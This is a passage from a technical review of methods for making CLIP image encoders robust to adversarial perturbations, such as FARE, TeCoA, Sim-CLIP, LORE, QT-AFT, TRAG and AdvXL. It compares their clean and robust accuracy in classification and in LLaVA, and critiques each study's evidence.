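| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA² moves clean embeddings about seven times as far as FARE² in squared distance, or 2.7 times as far in plain distance. Most of TeCoA's displacement occurs without an attack. Clean images account for 292.7 of TeCoA⁴'s 335.0, so TeCoA⁴ maps images to different embeddings, which stay fairly stable under attack. As expected, training FARE at the larger radius moves clean embeddings somewhat farther but reduces how far attacks can move them.

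FARE's lead here is expected, because it trains to reduce the quantity in the second column, on images from the same dataset. The measurement confirms that the training worked and that TeCoA leaves CLIP's embedding space. It doesn't show that TeCoA's embeddings are worse in themselves, and they classify ImageNet images better than FARE's. It also doesn't separate changes in length from changes in direction. A retrained connector could adjust fairly easily if TeCoA had mostly stretched the embeddings, but it couldn't recover lost visual detail.

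The choice of distance seems to matter little. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained FARE on ViT-B/32 with the sum of absolute differences in place of the sum of squares. On the datasets outside ImageNet, both versions had 48.6% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at 4/255. On ImageNet, the version with absolute differences did better by at most half a point. Both versions use the same frozen target, which is probably what makes them effective.

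### Sim-CLIP and the missing original

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, kept the label-free training but objected to FARE's squared distance. In spaces with many dimensions, they argue, distances between points become nearly uniform, so an attacked image may seem no closer to its clean version than to an unrelated picture. They add that squared distance favours pixel-level similarity over meaning. The second objection is mistaken because FARE compares embeddings, not pixels. The first would also apply to the cosine similarity they use instead, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is exactly 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the two measures rank pairs identically. Cosine similarity differs only in ignoring the vectors' lengths, which brings back the problem that Schlarmann and colleagues had found in TeCoA.

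Sim-CLIP passes the clean image and an attacked version through the same encoder, which gives the embeddings R_c and R_p. Its loss is

L = −½ · [ cos(R_p, sg(R_c)) + cos(R_c, sg(R_p)) ]

The operator sg, or stop-gradient, makes the optimiser treat a vector as a constant. The first term therefore moves the attacked embedding towards the clean one, and the second moves the clean embedding towards the attacked one. Hossain and Imteaj use the stop-gradient to prevent collapse, in which a useless encoder achieves a perfect cosine similarity of 1 by giving every image the same vector.

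Sim-CLIP's loss, as published, can't prevent this. The gradient of a function of two vectors is the sum of two parts, one for each vector with the other held constant. The gradients of Sim-CLIP's two loss terms are exactly those parts, each halved, so they add up to half the gradient of the plain cosine loss without stop-gradient. Other methods that use stop-gradient also pass one of the two embeddings through a small extra network, which breaks the symmetry, but Sim-CLIP's formula includes no such network.

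Sim-CLIP's loss also doesn't use a frozen copy of the original encoder. Suppose training rotated every image embedding by 90 degrees, so that (3, 4) became (−4, 3). Clean and attacked embeddings would rotate together, so the loss would stay the same. But the cosine similarity to a sentence embedded at (1, 0) would drop from 0.6 to −0.8, and classification would fail. DeACL guards against such drift. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) gives the DeACL objective two terms. The first keeps the clean output near the original encoder's, and the second, with twice the weight, keeps the attacked output near the clean one. Sim-CLIP has a counterpart only to the second.

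Sim-CLIP presumably stays near CLIP because of its training schedule. It starts from CLIP's weights and trains for two epochs at the same low learning rate as FARE, and once the encoder gives clean and attacked images similar embeddings, the loss does little to move it further. This may well be enough, since Hossain and Imteaj report that LLaVA captions clean images as well with their encoder as with the original. But the loss does not enforce this closeness, so longer training or larger steps could undo it without raising the loss.

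The published description may also differ from what the code does. It gives FARE's loss without the frozen copy, and its formula for the training attack uses each image's true label, although the method is supposed to discard labels. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (2024), uses the same loss and credits it with "effectively obfuscating gradients". This is a warning sign in research on adversarial images, because obfuscated gradients keep an attack from finding adversarial images that still exist and that a better attack may find. Hossain and Imteaj may have meant the phrase loosely, but their results need confirmation with strong attacks more than most.

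### Closeness as a constraint

Another line of criticism accepts FARE's frozen target and asks for a firmer hold on clean images. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training, above all at large radii such as 8/255 and 10/255, and may never fully recover. FARE has no setting that controls how much clean accuracy to give up. Their method minimises the same adversarial distance as FARE but adds a condition for clean images:

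‖φ(x) − φ_Org(x)‖² ≤ ρ · ‖φ_Org(x)‖²

ρ sets how far an embedding may move. With ρ = 0.1, an embedding of length 5 may move by a squared distance of up to 2.5, or a distance of about 1.6. Because the distance limit is proportional to the embedding's length, it allows the same maximum change in direction for long and short embeddings.

A strict condition on every image is hard to enforce when training a neural network, so LORE uses a penalty instead. Each image has a multiplier λ(x), and the loss adds λ(x) times the amount by which the image exceeds its limit. A small auxiliary network computes the multiplier from the original embedding. After each attack, the optimiser updates the encoder several times and then the auxiliary network once. The auxiliary update raises the multiplier for kinds of images that exceed the limit and lowers it for those within it. Khodabandeh and colleagues also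 tried a simpler penalty on clean distance, with one fixed weight for all images, but LORE was more robust at the same clean accuracy.

The condition is too loose to guarantee that LORE preserves accuracy. It implies that no similarity to any sentence changes by more than 2√ρ, which is 0.63 for ρ = 0.1. The geometry gives a tighter bound, since a vector that moves by at most 32% of its length can turn by at most 18.4 degrees, but even then a similarity could change by 0.32, ten times the gap between "dog" and "cat". As with FARE's theorem, the effect on accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

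Khodabandeh and colleagues trained LORE and FARE on ImageNet with ViT-B/32 and tested them on the same 13 other datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues use. At a training radius of 1/255, LORE's average clean accuracy was only half a point higher than FARE's (60.5% against 60.0%). At 4/255 the lead grew to 5.5 points, with gains of similar size under attack. But Schlarmann and colleagues had published considerably better results for a FARE⁴ encoder of the same size than Khodabandeh and colleagues got for theirs.

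| Encoder (ViT-B/32, average of 13 datasets) | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE⁴, trained by Khodabandeh and colleagues | 44.7% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
| LORE⁴ | 50.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |
| FARE⁴, trained by Schlarmann and colleagues | 48.6% | 33.7% | 21.9% |

The two groups' scores for the original CLIP nearly match (64.0% and 64.1%), so differences in testing are unlikely to explain the gap. Against the better FARE encoder, LORE's lead shrinks to 1.6 points on clean images and 0.6 points at 4/255. A constraint only rules out some solutions, so it can't lower the best achievable adversarial loss, and any gain in robustness has to come from smoother training. If a well-tuned FARE run already trains smoothly at 4/255, the constraint can add little robustness.

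LORE looks more useful at larger radii. Khodabandeh and colleagues applied both methods to DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta trained without text, and classified ImageNet with a fixed classification layer on top. With the small version trained at 8/255, FARE reached 55.1% clean accuracy and LORE 75.1%. Under attack at 8/255, FARE scored 8.1% and LORE 13.7%. Schlarmann and colleagues had claimed, without testing it, that embedding preservation should work for encoders other than CLIP, and this experiment supports that claim.

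### The same target for text

All of these methods leave CLIP's text encoder unchanged, but it is also vulnerable to small changes in a sentence. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adapts FARE's loss to text. Its method, LEAF, trains the text encoder to give an altered sentence the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The radius is the number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements allowed, usually one.

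Gradients can't adjust characters in small steps the way they adjust pixels, so the training attack tries random edits. It puts a space at each of 50 randomly chosen positions in the sentence and keeps the position where this moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding most. An edit may not create a new English word, because changing "cat" to "car" changes the sentence's meaning, and the embedding should change too. Without this rule, training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%, because the text encoder learned to treat different words as the same and no longer matched the image encoder.

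With the rule, LEAF's text encoder worked well with a FARE image encoder on ViT-L/14. On AG-News, a dataset of news items to sort by topic, accuracy under one-character attacks rose from 44.5% to 63.2%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.6% and robust accuracy at 2/255 from 47.6% to 46.0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately, and an advantage of the approach is that they still work together. Each is trained to match its own original embeddings, so its training doesn't depend on how the other has changed. TeCoA's image encoder, by contrast, is trained against particular text embeddings, which a new text encoder would shift. Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks that alter the image and the sentence together.

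The same work extended FARE to larger CLIP models. On ViT-H/14, training at 2/255 raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from zero to 48.4% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. The results were worse on the larger ViT-g/14, where clean accuracy fell by 4 points and robust accuracy reached 41.8%, perhaps because memory limits forced a smaller batch size.

### Leaving the weights alone

The surest way to preserve CLIP is not to change its weights. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (March 2026) reached this position in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* by replacing the layers of the original CLIP with FARE's layers one at a time, from the input upwards, and measuring robust accuracy at 4/255 on Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects. FARE's first layer alone, which turns patches of pixels into vectors, raised robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Adding the attention module of the first transformer block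 raised it to 80.7%, and later layers contributed little. On a dataset of flowers, replacing the deeper layers lowered both clean and robust accuracy. They conclude that the early layers provide the robustness and that the deeper ones mainly overfit to ImageNet.

FARE's first layer responds less to fine detail and more to broad shapes than the original CLIP's, so it blurs the image, which removes part of the perturbation. FARE's first attention module hardly responds to the image. Its output for a random photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to its output for a plain white picture, compared with 0.37 in the original CLIP.

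Their method, R-Adapt, imitates both effects and freezes everything else. A filter blurs the image slightly, and a fixed matrix A, the anchor, replaces most of the first attention module's output h, which becomes 0.8A + 0.2h. The image still reaches the later layers through the connection that bypasses the module. In the strongest version, R-Adapt⁺, training changes only the anchor and uses 2,000 ImageNet images instead of 1.28 million. Nie and colleagues report an average clean accuracy of 67.0% over 16 datasets, against 56.2% for FARE and 69.8% for the original CLIP. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 57.2%, against 52.8% for FARE.

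R-Adapt⁺ needs less training than FARE, but the difference is smaller than the headline figure. R-Adapt⁺ goes through its 2,000 images ten times and FARE goes through ImageNet twice, so FARE attacks 128 times as many images. R-Adapt⁺ is also a supervised method, because it learns its anchor from class labels with the usual cross-entropy loss, though it needs only 2,000 labels.

The robustness figures are harder to accept. In this comparison, FARE loses only 3.4 points under attack at 4/255 and TeCoA only 1.4. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked their own encoders at the same radius, FARE⁴'s average fell from 61.1% to 32.4% and TeCoA⁴'s from 54.2% to 31.9%. The most likely explanation is that this comparison used a much weaker attack, since the datasets partly overlap and the remaining differences between them can hardly account for so large a gap. Nie and colleagues also do not state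 whether their attacks took the blur and the anchor into account, although an attacker can compute gradients through both. If the attacks were aimed at the plain CLIP model, the blur would have erased much of each perturbation, and the results would be weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who knows of the defence. One variant of R-Adapt uses no adversarial training, only the blur and an anchor computed from a white picture, yet it supposedly reaches 48.4% at a radius where the original CLIP has 0%. Such a large gain from so simple a defence needs to be tested with an attack designed against it.

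The gain in clean accuracy does not depend on any attack, and it supports the view that FARE changes more of CLIP than it needs to. Most later work has still built on FARE's loss. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) starts three encoders from the same CLIP weights. It trains one with text, as in TeCoA, and one with FARE's loss, then uses embedding alignment to combine them in the third.

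## The case for captions and combined objectives

A developer can combine TeCoA's text supervision with FARE's frozen target, and since 2025 several groups have argued that developers don't have to choose between class labels and no text. They say that a class name describes too little of an image, so training on class names leads to overfitting, and that image-only training ignores the text that attackers target. They propose training on richer text, usually captions, and most add a loss term that keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP.

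The best argument for using text in fine-tuning is that it shows which directions of change in the embedding matter most. FARE trains without text, and if it kept an image's embedding completely fixed under attack, the embedding's similarity to every sentence would stay the same and text-guided attacks would fail. In practice, attacks still shift the embedding somewhat, and a shift of a given length can be harmless in one direction but change the best-matching label from "dog" to "cat" in another.

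### Attacks on an image and its caption

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* introduced the first of these methods, QT-AFT, in July 2025. Before training, a vision-language model (InternVL-2.5-8B) captions every ImageNet training picture, prompted to describe it in detail within 50 words. Longer captions might not fit in CLIP's text encoder, which accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Each training step takes a batch of 128 pictures with their captions. For each picture x, ten PGD steps within a radius of 4/255 look for the altered version z that makes this loss as large as possible:

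L = ‖φ(z) − φ_Org(x)‖² − λ · log [ exp(s · cos(φ(z), ψ(t))) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(φ(z), ψ(tⱼ))) ]

Here t is the picture's own caption, tⱼ ranges over all 128 captions in the batch, and λ is 10. The first term is FARE's loss and the second is TeCoA's, with captions in place of class sentences. The attack therefore moves the picture's embedding away from the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture and from the picture's own caption, towards other pictures' captions. The optimiser adjusts the image encoder's weights to reduce the same loss on the attacked pictures, while the text encoder stays frozen.

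Two photographs of Labradors have the same class sentence. But if one dog stands beside a duck pond and the other lies on a sofa, their captions differ, so the encoder has to retain information about the pond and the sofa.

### What the training attacks disturb

To support the argument, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measures how much different training attacks lower an image's cosine similarity to its clean version, its class sentence and its caption. The figures are averages over 10,000 ImageNet images.

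| Training attack | Clean image | Class sentence | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.285 | 0.313 |
| TeCoA | 0.597 | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.271 | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Captions only | 0.576 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| FARE and class labels | 0.404 | 0.099 | 0.155 |
| QT-AFT | 0.370 | 0.171 | 0.091 |

The measurement supports the criticism of TeCoA, whose attacks cut similarity to the class sentence by 58% but similarity to the caption by only 35%. It supports the criticism of FARE less well. FARE's attacks use no text, yet they halve similarity to the caption, a larger drop than TeCoA's attacks cause. QT-AFT's attacks lower it further, but similarity to the class sentence, which a zero-shot classifier uses, is the same as under FARE's attacks.

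As expected, each attack also does well on the quantity it was designed to reduce. The table has no figures for wrong sentences, although an attack succeeds only when one of them scores higher than the correct one. Only training on these attacks can show whether they make better training material.

### Labels, captions and parts of speech

The most useful ablation keeps FARE's loss term and changes only the text. On ViT-B/16, a CLIP model that needs more compute than ViT-B/32 and less than ViT-L/14, FARE averaged 22.4% robust accuracy over 16 unseen datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adding class labels raised the average to 23.3%, and using captions instead raised it to 25.8%. Replacing labels with captions therefore accounts for 2.5 of the 3.4 points by which QT-AFT beats FARE. On ImageNet, however, labels raised robust accuracy from 20.0% to 26.9%, while captions lowered it slightly to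 19.6%. These results are consistent with labels mainly teaching the encoder its training classes.

A second set of experiments removed some of the words from the captions.

| Captions used in training | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 25.8% |
| Nouns only | 25.6% |
| Without function words | 24.9% |
| Without adjectives and adverbs | 24.3% |
| Complete, in random order | 24.0% |
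| Without nouns | 23.2% |

*Quality Text, Robust Vision* gives only weak evidence for its conclusion that adjectives and adverbs help because colours, shapes and sizes carry over to new classes. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered performance by 1.5 points, but removing everything except nouns lowered it by only 0.2. Much of that difference is probably variation between training runs. Only the loss from removing nouns is large enough to take seriously.

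The paper also reports that removing nouns raised robust accuracy from 14.6% to 20.8% on DTD, a dataset of textures whose labels are adjectives such as "striped". The idea is plausible, but all twelve DTD scores in this ablation are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that the test used 96 images and that the improvement was six images.

Tuning λ affects QT-AFT's robust accuracy about as much as wording does. With λ at 1, 5, 10 and 15, robust accuracy was 24.7%, 24.9%, 25.8% and 24.4%. QT-AFT beat FARE by at least two percentage points at every setting, so its lead in these tests doesn't depend on a favorable λ, but the published figure is the best of the four. On the larger ViT-L/14, QT-AFT's robust average was slightly below FARE's, though its clean accuracy was higher.

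### Human captions and a robust LLaVA

In July 2026, some of the inventors of PMG-AFT tried a similar combination for assistants. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, trained ViT-L/14 on COCO, whose captions people wrote. Their method, DAFT, has one branch that computes FARE's loss with a frozen copy of the original encoder and another that compares the attacked image with captions. The caption loss is

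L = max( cos(φ(z), ψ(t⁻)) − cos(φ(z), ψ(t)) + 0.2, 0 )

where t is the image's own caption and t⁻ the most similar wrong caption in the batch of 64. If an attacked image has a similarity of 0.24 to its own caption and 0.27 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.23. It reaches zero only when the right caption leads by 0.2, far more than the few hundredths that usually separate sentences in CLIP, so this term almost always has an effect. The total loss adds half of FARE's loss to it, and the attack and the weight update both use the total.

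COCO also has category labels, so Wang and colleagues could train TeCoA and FARE on the same pictures. They then put each encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The table gives average CIDEr scores over two captioning datasets and average accuracy over four question-answering datasets.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | VQA, clean | VQA, 2/255 | VQA, 4/255 |
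|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 102.4 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 | 41.5 | 32.7 | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

At 2/255, DAFT leads TeCoA by 14.9 CIDEr points, but FARE, which uses no captions, leads it by 12.6. Compared with FARE, DAFT gains 2.3 points under attack and loses 1.9 on clean images. This may be a real improvement, or it may be the usual exchange of clean performance for robustness, which FARE can also make with a higher learning rate or a larger training radius. Determining which would require comparing DAFT and FARE at equal clean performance. COCO also favours DAFT, which was trained on COCO captions. Its gain over FARE at 2/255 was 3.0 points on COCO but 1.6 on Flickr30k, the other captioning dataset.

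The ablation shows that captions are a poor substitute for the original embedding but improve results modestly when combined with it. At 2/255, the caption branch alone reached 33.7% robust accuracy in zero-shot classification and 30.1 CIDEr in LLaVA. The image branch alone, which is FARE, reached 37.7% and 39.2, and the two branches together reached 38.9% and 41.5.

Two other rows of the ablations are hard to accept as described. One supposedly replaces captions with category labels while keeping the image branch, but its three scores are identical to PMG-AFT's, so it was probably PMG-AFT, which has no such branch. That row can't show how much better captions are than labels. In the other row, the caption loss uses the least similar wrong caption in the batch, and robust accuracy in classification falls to 0.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that such a caption is too easy, so the encoder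 soon stops learning from the loss. But the image branch would still train the encoder if the caption loss were zero, and that branch alone reaches 37.7%.

### Text from the web

AdvFLYP (April 2026) changes the training data as well. Xing, Wang and colleagues, in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that fine-tuning should resemble CLIP's original training as closely as possible. They collected one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public web dataset, and used CLIP's own contrastive loss with batches of 256. The attack alters all 256 images jointly to raise the batch's loss.

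Web texts are noisy, so the full version adds two terms that limit how far the encoder drifts. One compares probabilities over the texts in the batch, as PMG-AFT does over class names. The other compares the fine-tuned encoder's embedding of the attacked image with its embedding of the clean image and with the frozen encoder's embedding of the attacked image.

On ViT-B/32, under AutoAttack at 1/255, average robust accuracy over 14 datasets was 32.2% for TeCoA, 34.9% for basic AdvFLYP and 37.7% for full AdvFLYP. About half of the gain over TeCoA comes from the two extra terms in the full version. The term on probabilities raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points, while the term on embeddings raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points.

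Xing and colleagues ran two further tests on ImageNet to separate the effects of the contrastive loss, the texts and the pictures. Using the contrastive loss with class labels gave 31.2%, slightly worse than TeCoA, probably because more than a fifth of the pictures in a batch of 256 from 1,000 classes share their class with another, and the loss then treats a correct sentence as wrong. Adding PMG-AFT's term raised this to 33.3%. Replacing the labels with generated captions and adding the term on embeddings raised it further to 36.9%. The embedding term did not improve robustness when they added it to PMG-AFT, so most of the last 3.6 points probably come from the captions. This is the best evidence so far that captions are in themselves better than labels.

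Moving from captioned ImageNet to web pairs added only another 0.8 points. This may understate the value of web pictures, because their texts are worse than generated captions. The choice of data seems to matter more for clean accuracy. Without attacks, fine-tuning on 100,000 web pairs left CLIP's average unchanged at 62.1%, while fine-tuning on 100,000 ImageNet pictures lowered it to 60.5%.

The comparison with FARE is less convincing because the FARE encoder that AdvFLYP beat was probably undertrained. It had the best clean accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders, 59.5% against 55.8% for full AdvFLYP, but its robust accuracy was only 21.0%, eleven points below TeCoA's. When *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* repeated the training at the same radius on the same model, FARE and TeCoA had nearly equal robust accuracy, at 38.7% and 38.4%.

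### Many descriptions of one class

Describing each class instead of each image enriches the text with less work. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, from February 2026, first tests single-template attacks on pictures of six kinds of animals. The attacks always lowered the pictures' similarity to "A photo of a {label}". Similarity to descriptions from a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", fell for only 64.8% of the attacked pictures. With a measure that also compares separate crops of the picture, it fell for 28.6%.

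The paper infers that attacks on one template overfit to its wording and make weak training material. The 64.8% figure supports this, but the 28.6% figure is weaker evidence because cropping can disrupt a perturbation whatever the text. Neither figure measures how often CLIP would have misclassified the attacked pictures with the richer descriptions, which is what a user would care about.

SAFT uses a language model to describe what each class looks like, then keeps the five descriptions closest to the class name to filter out details the model invented. During training, the attack lowers the image's average similarity to all five descriptions, and the weight update raises it. The rest of the loss comes from TGA-ZSR, which uses attention maps. After training on Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, SAFT averaged 35.4% robust accuracy over 15 other datasets under a 100-step PGD attack, 3.9 points more than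 TGA-ZSR. Without the filter, its lead was 2.1 points, so the quality of the descriptions matters as well as their number.

Under AutoAttack the lead shrank to 1.2 points, close to the standard deviation of SAFT's PGD score across three training runs (1.0). Published results also conflict for TGA-ZSR, the method SAFT builds on. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* reports 28.9% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack, but Xing and colleagues measured 0.07% at the same radius for a version trained on ImageNet. That version scored 37.9% under PGD, and such a large drop suggests obfuscated gradients. Until someone explains the discrepancy between the two AutoAttack results, SAFT's gains under PGD deserve little weight.

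### Limits on drift from the text encoder

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (TRAG, October 2026) builds on the idea that some directions of displacement matter more than others. FARE penalises displacement equally in all directions, while methods that match predictions, such as AGFT, penalise it only along differences between the sentences on their list. TRAG looks for an intermediate penalty by testing how CLIP's text encoder reacts to small changes in its input.

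The text encoder receives each word piece as a vector. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names, TRAG computes the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output would move if the input vectors changed slightly. The singular value decomposition J = UΣVᵀ separates this into output directions (the columns of U) and the strength of the response along each (the entries of Σ). TRAG turns them into a penalty matrix for the class,

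W = UΣUᵀ / √n

where n is the number of word pieces in the name. Directions in which the text embedding moves easily get a high penalty, on the assumption that they correspond to differences in meaning. For each training image, TRAG averages the matrices of all classes, weighted by the probabilities that the original CLIP assigns to the clean image, and rescales the result to a matrix M with a fixed total weight. The loss is then

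L = L_TeCoA + 15 · dᵀ M d

where d is the displacement of the attacked embedding from the original clean one, with both scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, M might weight the first direction by 1.6 and the second by 0.4. A displacement of 0.1 then costs 0.016 along the first and 0.004 along the second, while an equal penalty would charge 0.010 for either.

On ViT-B/32, trained and tested at 2/255, TRAG averaged 59.6% clean and 35.1% robust accuracy over 16 datasets, including ImageNet, against 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE. Little of the robustness gain comes from the text encoder's responses. Replacing M with an equal penalty in all directions, with everything else unchanged, gave 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy. So 5.1 of the 5.8 points come from adding TeCoA's loss to a FARE-like term and from a different training recipe. Giving each class the penalty matrix of another class, chosen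 at random, lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points.

TRAG's results are therefore better evidence for combined objectives in general than for its own refinement. They also show that staying as close as possible to the original embedding is not always best for classification. TRAG's embeddings are farther from the original ones than FARE's are, yet TRAG preserved 46.3% of the original CLIP's correct predictions under attack, while FARE preserved 39.7%. The difference was smaller in LLaVA with no further training. Under a strong attack at 2/255, TRAG's encoder scored 73.5 CIDEr on COCO, compared with 71.3 for QT-AFT's and 70.1 for FARE's.

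### The same data for every method

To test TRAG, a group with no stake in whether QT-AFT beats FARE retrained TRAG's competitors, including both of these methods. On ImageNet, QT-AFT's lead over FARE in robust accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 points across three sizes of vision transformer and several perturbation radii, much smaller than in the original tests. Its clean accuracy was sometimes slightly lower than FARE's.

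Captions helped more when *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* trained all the methods on CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images. The scores below are ViT-B/16 averages over the same 16 classification datasets, with attacks at 2/255.

| Method, trained on CC3M | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 57.0% | 29.0% |
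| FARE | 59.4% | 30.1% |
| QT-AFT | 60.0% | 32.6% |
| AGFT | 56.9% | 33.9% |
| TRAG | 61.8% | 35.1% |

CC3M has no class labels, so TeCoA's loss presumably compared images with captions here. TeCoA still came last, which is consistent with the weak result from DAFT's caption branch alone. AdvFLYP fell behind FARE once both used the same data. QT-AFT, which adds captions to FARE's target, beat FARE by 2.5 points under attack and 0.6 points on clean images.

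The benefit was larger in retrieval, where the model finds the image that fits a sentence. On Flickr30k with attacked images, QT-AFT ranked the right image first for 44.8% of sentences, compared with 39.3% for FARE. Captions seem to help most when the task uses full sentences.

### What captions cost

Captioning ImageNet for QT-AFT took about ten days on two A100 GPUs, whereas training ViT-B/16 took ten hours on one, so captioning used about 48 times as much computing as training. For ViT-L/14, which trained for six days on four GPUs, captioning used slightly less computing than training. A smaller captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, finished in three days on one GPU, and the resulting encoder was nearly as robust (25.5% against 25.8%). Developers can also reuse a dataset's captions for every later encoder.

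The alternatives avoid most of this expense but have other drawbacks. COCO already has human-written captions, but for far fewer images than ImageNet contains. Web images come with text, but it is often inaccurate. SAFT needs only a few descriptions per class, but using them raised training time by 40% and memory by 83% compared with TGA-ZSR. TRAG needs no captions for classification, and computing its 1,000 penalty matrices took about six minutes.

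## The case against staying compatible with the original encoder

The methods so far start from CLIP's weights and change them in a training run of hours or days. In early 2025, two groups argued that such short training cannot make an encoder very robust, and that researchers keep it short because they want the encoder to stay close to CLIP. The two groups preferred to adversarially pretrain an encoder on web-scale data and then train the assistant around it, so that the connector and the language model learn to use whatever vectors the new encoder produces.

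### A linear test for choosing an encoder

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, object that FARE trains for only two epochs to preserve CLIP's abilities, and that its gains in assistants are modest as a result. They used two encoders from AdvXL, a family of robust image classifiers that another group had adversarially pretrained on billion-scale web data, with targets from CLIP's frozen text encoder, and then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet.

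A robust classifier may have discarded much of what a language model needs, and training an assistant just to find out is expensive. *Robust-LLaVA* therefore proposes a cheap test. Write φ_r for the robust encoder and φ_Org for the original CLIP encoder. With both frozen, six epochs of training on ImageNet pictures fit a matrix W that makes

‖φ_Org(x) − W φ_r(x)‖²

as small as possible on average. The vector W φ_r(x) then lies in CLIP's space, where it can serve for zero-shot classification with CLIP's text embeddings. The encoder's score is its accuracy on six datasets under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

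A matrix W can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates, but it can't restore lost information. If a robust encoder rotated every CLIP embedding by 90 degrees, giving (−4, 3) where CLIP gives (3, 4), W would rotate them back and the encoder would pass the test. An encoder that no longer distinguished cats from dogs would fail with any W. LLaVA's connector can also undo a rotation if it is trained with the new encoder, so the test measures roughly the right thing.

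The two AdvXL encoders kept between 40% and 85% robust accuracy, depending on the dataset, while smaller encoders trained only on ImageNet stayed below 60% on every dataset. In later work from June 2026, Malik and colleagues presented the test as a way to predict which encoders will work well in an assistant. The evidence for this is weak because they built assistants with only three of the robust encoders whose test results they published, two that did well and one that did poorly. The two good ones are also several times larger than the third, so ranking them by size would have predicted the same outcome.

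The test is also awkward evidence for the case against compatibility. It favors encoders whose output is related to CLIP's by a linear map W, and AdvXL probably does well because it was pretrained against CLIP's own text encoder. FARE in effect requires W to be the identity matrix. The AdvXL encoders don't have to meet that requirement, but they are still compatible with CLIP in a looser sense.

### LLaVA with a different encoder

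Both studies then trained LLaVA in its usual two stages with a robust encoder in place of CLIP's. In *Robust-LLaVA*, the larger AdvXL encoder scored 76.6 CIDEr on COCO under attack at 4/255, more than twice FARE⁴'s 35.1. But it has about a billion parameters, over three times as many as FARE⁴, and it did worse on clean images. The difference was largest on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in images, where clean accuracy was 24.3% with AdvXL, 33.4% with FARE⁴ and 44.1% with the original CLIP.

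The 2026 study removed both weaknesses. It added versions of AdvXL that had the web-scale pretraining but not the ImageNet stage. One of them, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. Malik and colleagues also retrained FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ at LLaVA's resolution of 336 × 336 pixels, so that no encoder had the advantage of higher-resolution images. They attacked 500 images per dataset with the APGD ensemble, which uses several reference answers as targets and repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on images where the earlier attacks failed. The table gives averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy).

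| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | VQA, clean | VQA, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

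At equal size, AdvXLCLIP-L scores more than three times as high as FARE⁴ on captioning under attack, and it also does better on clean images. These differences are much too large to be sampling error. On VizWiz, however, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people, FARE⁴ scored slightly higher under attack, at 23.9% to AdvXLCLIP-L's 23.0%.

The ImageNet stage was harmful. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H are the same size and differ mainly in whether they went through it. Without it, the average captioning score rose from 82.9 to 100.0 on clean images and from 32.9 to 44.2 under attack, and clean accuracy on TextVQA rose from 21.0% to 42.3%. One would expect this from the overfitting objection to TeCoA, since classifying images into ImageNet's categories requires little information about the shapes of letters.

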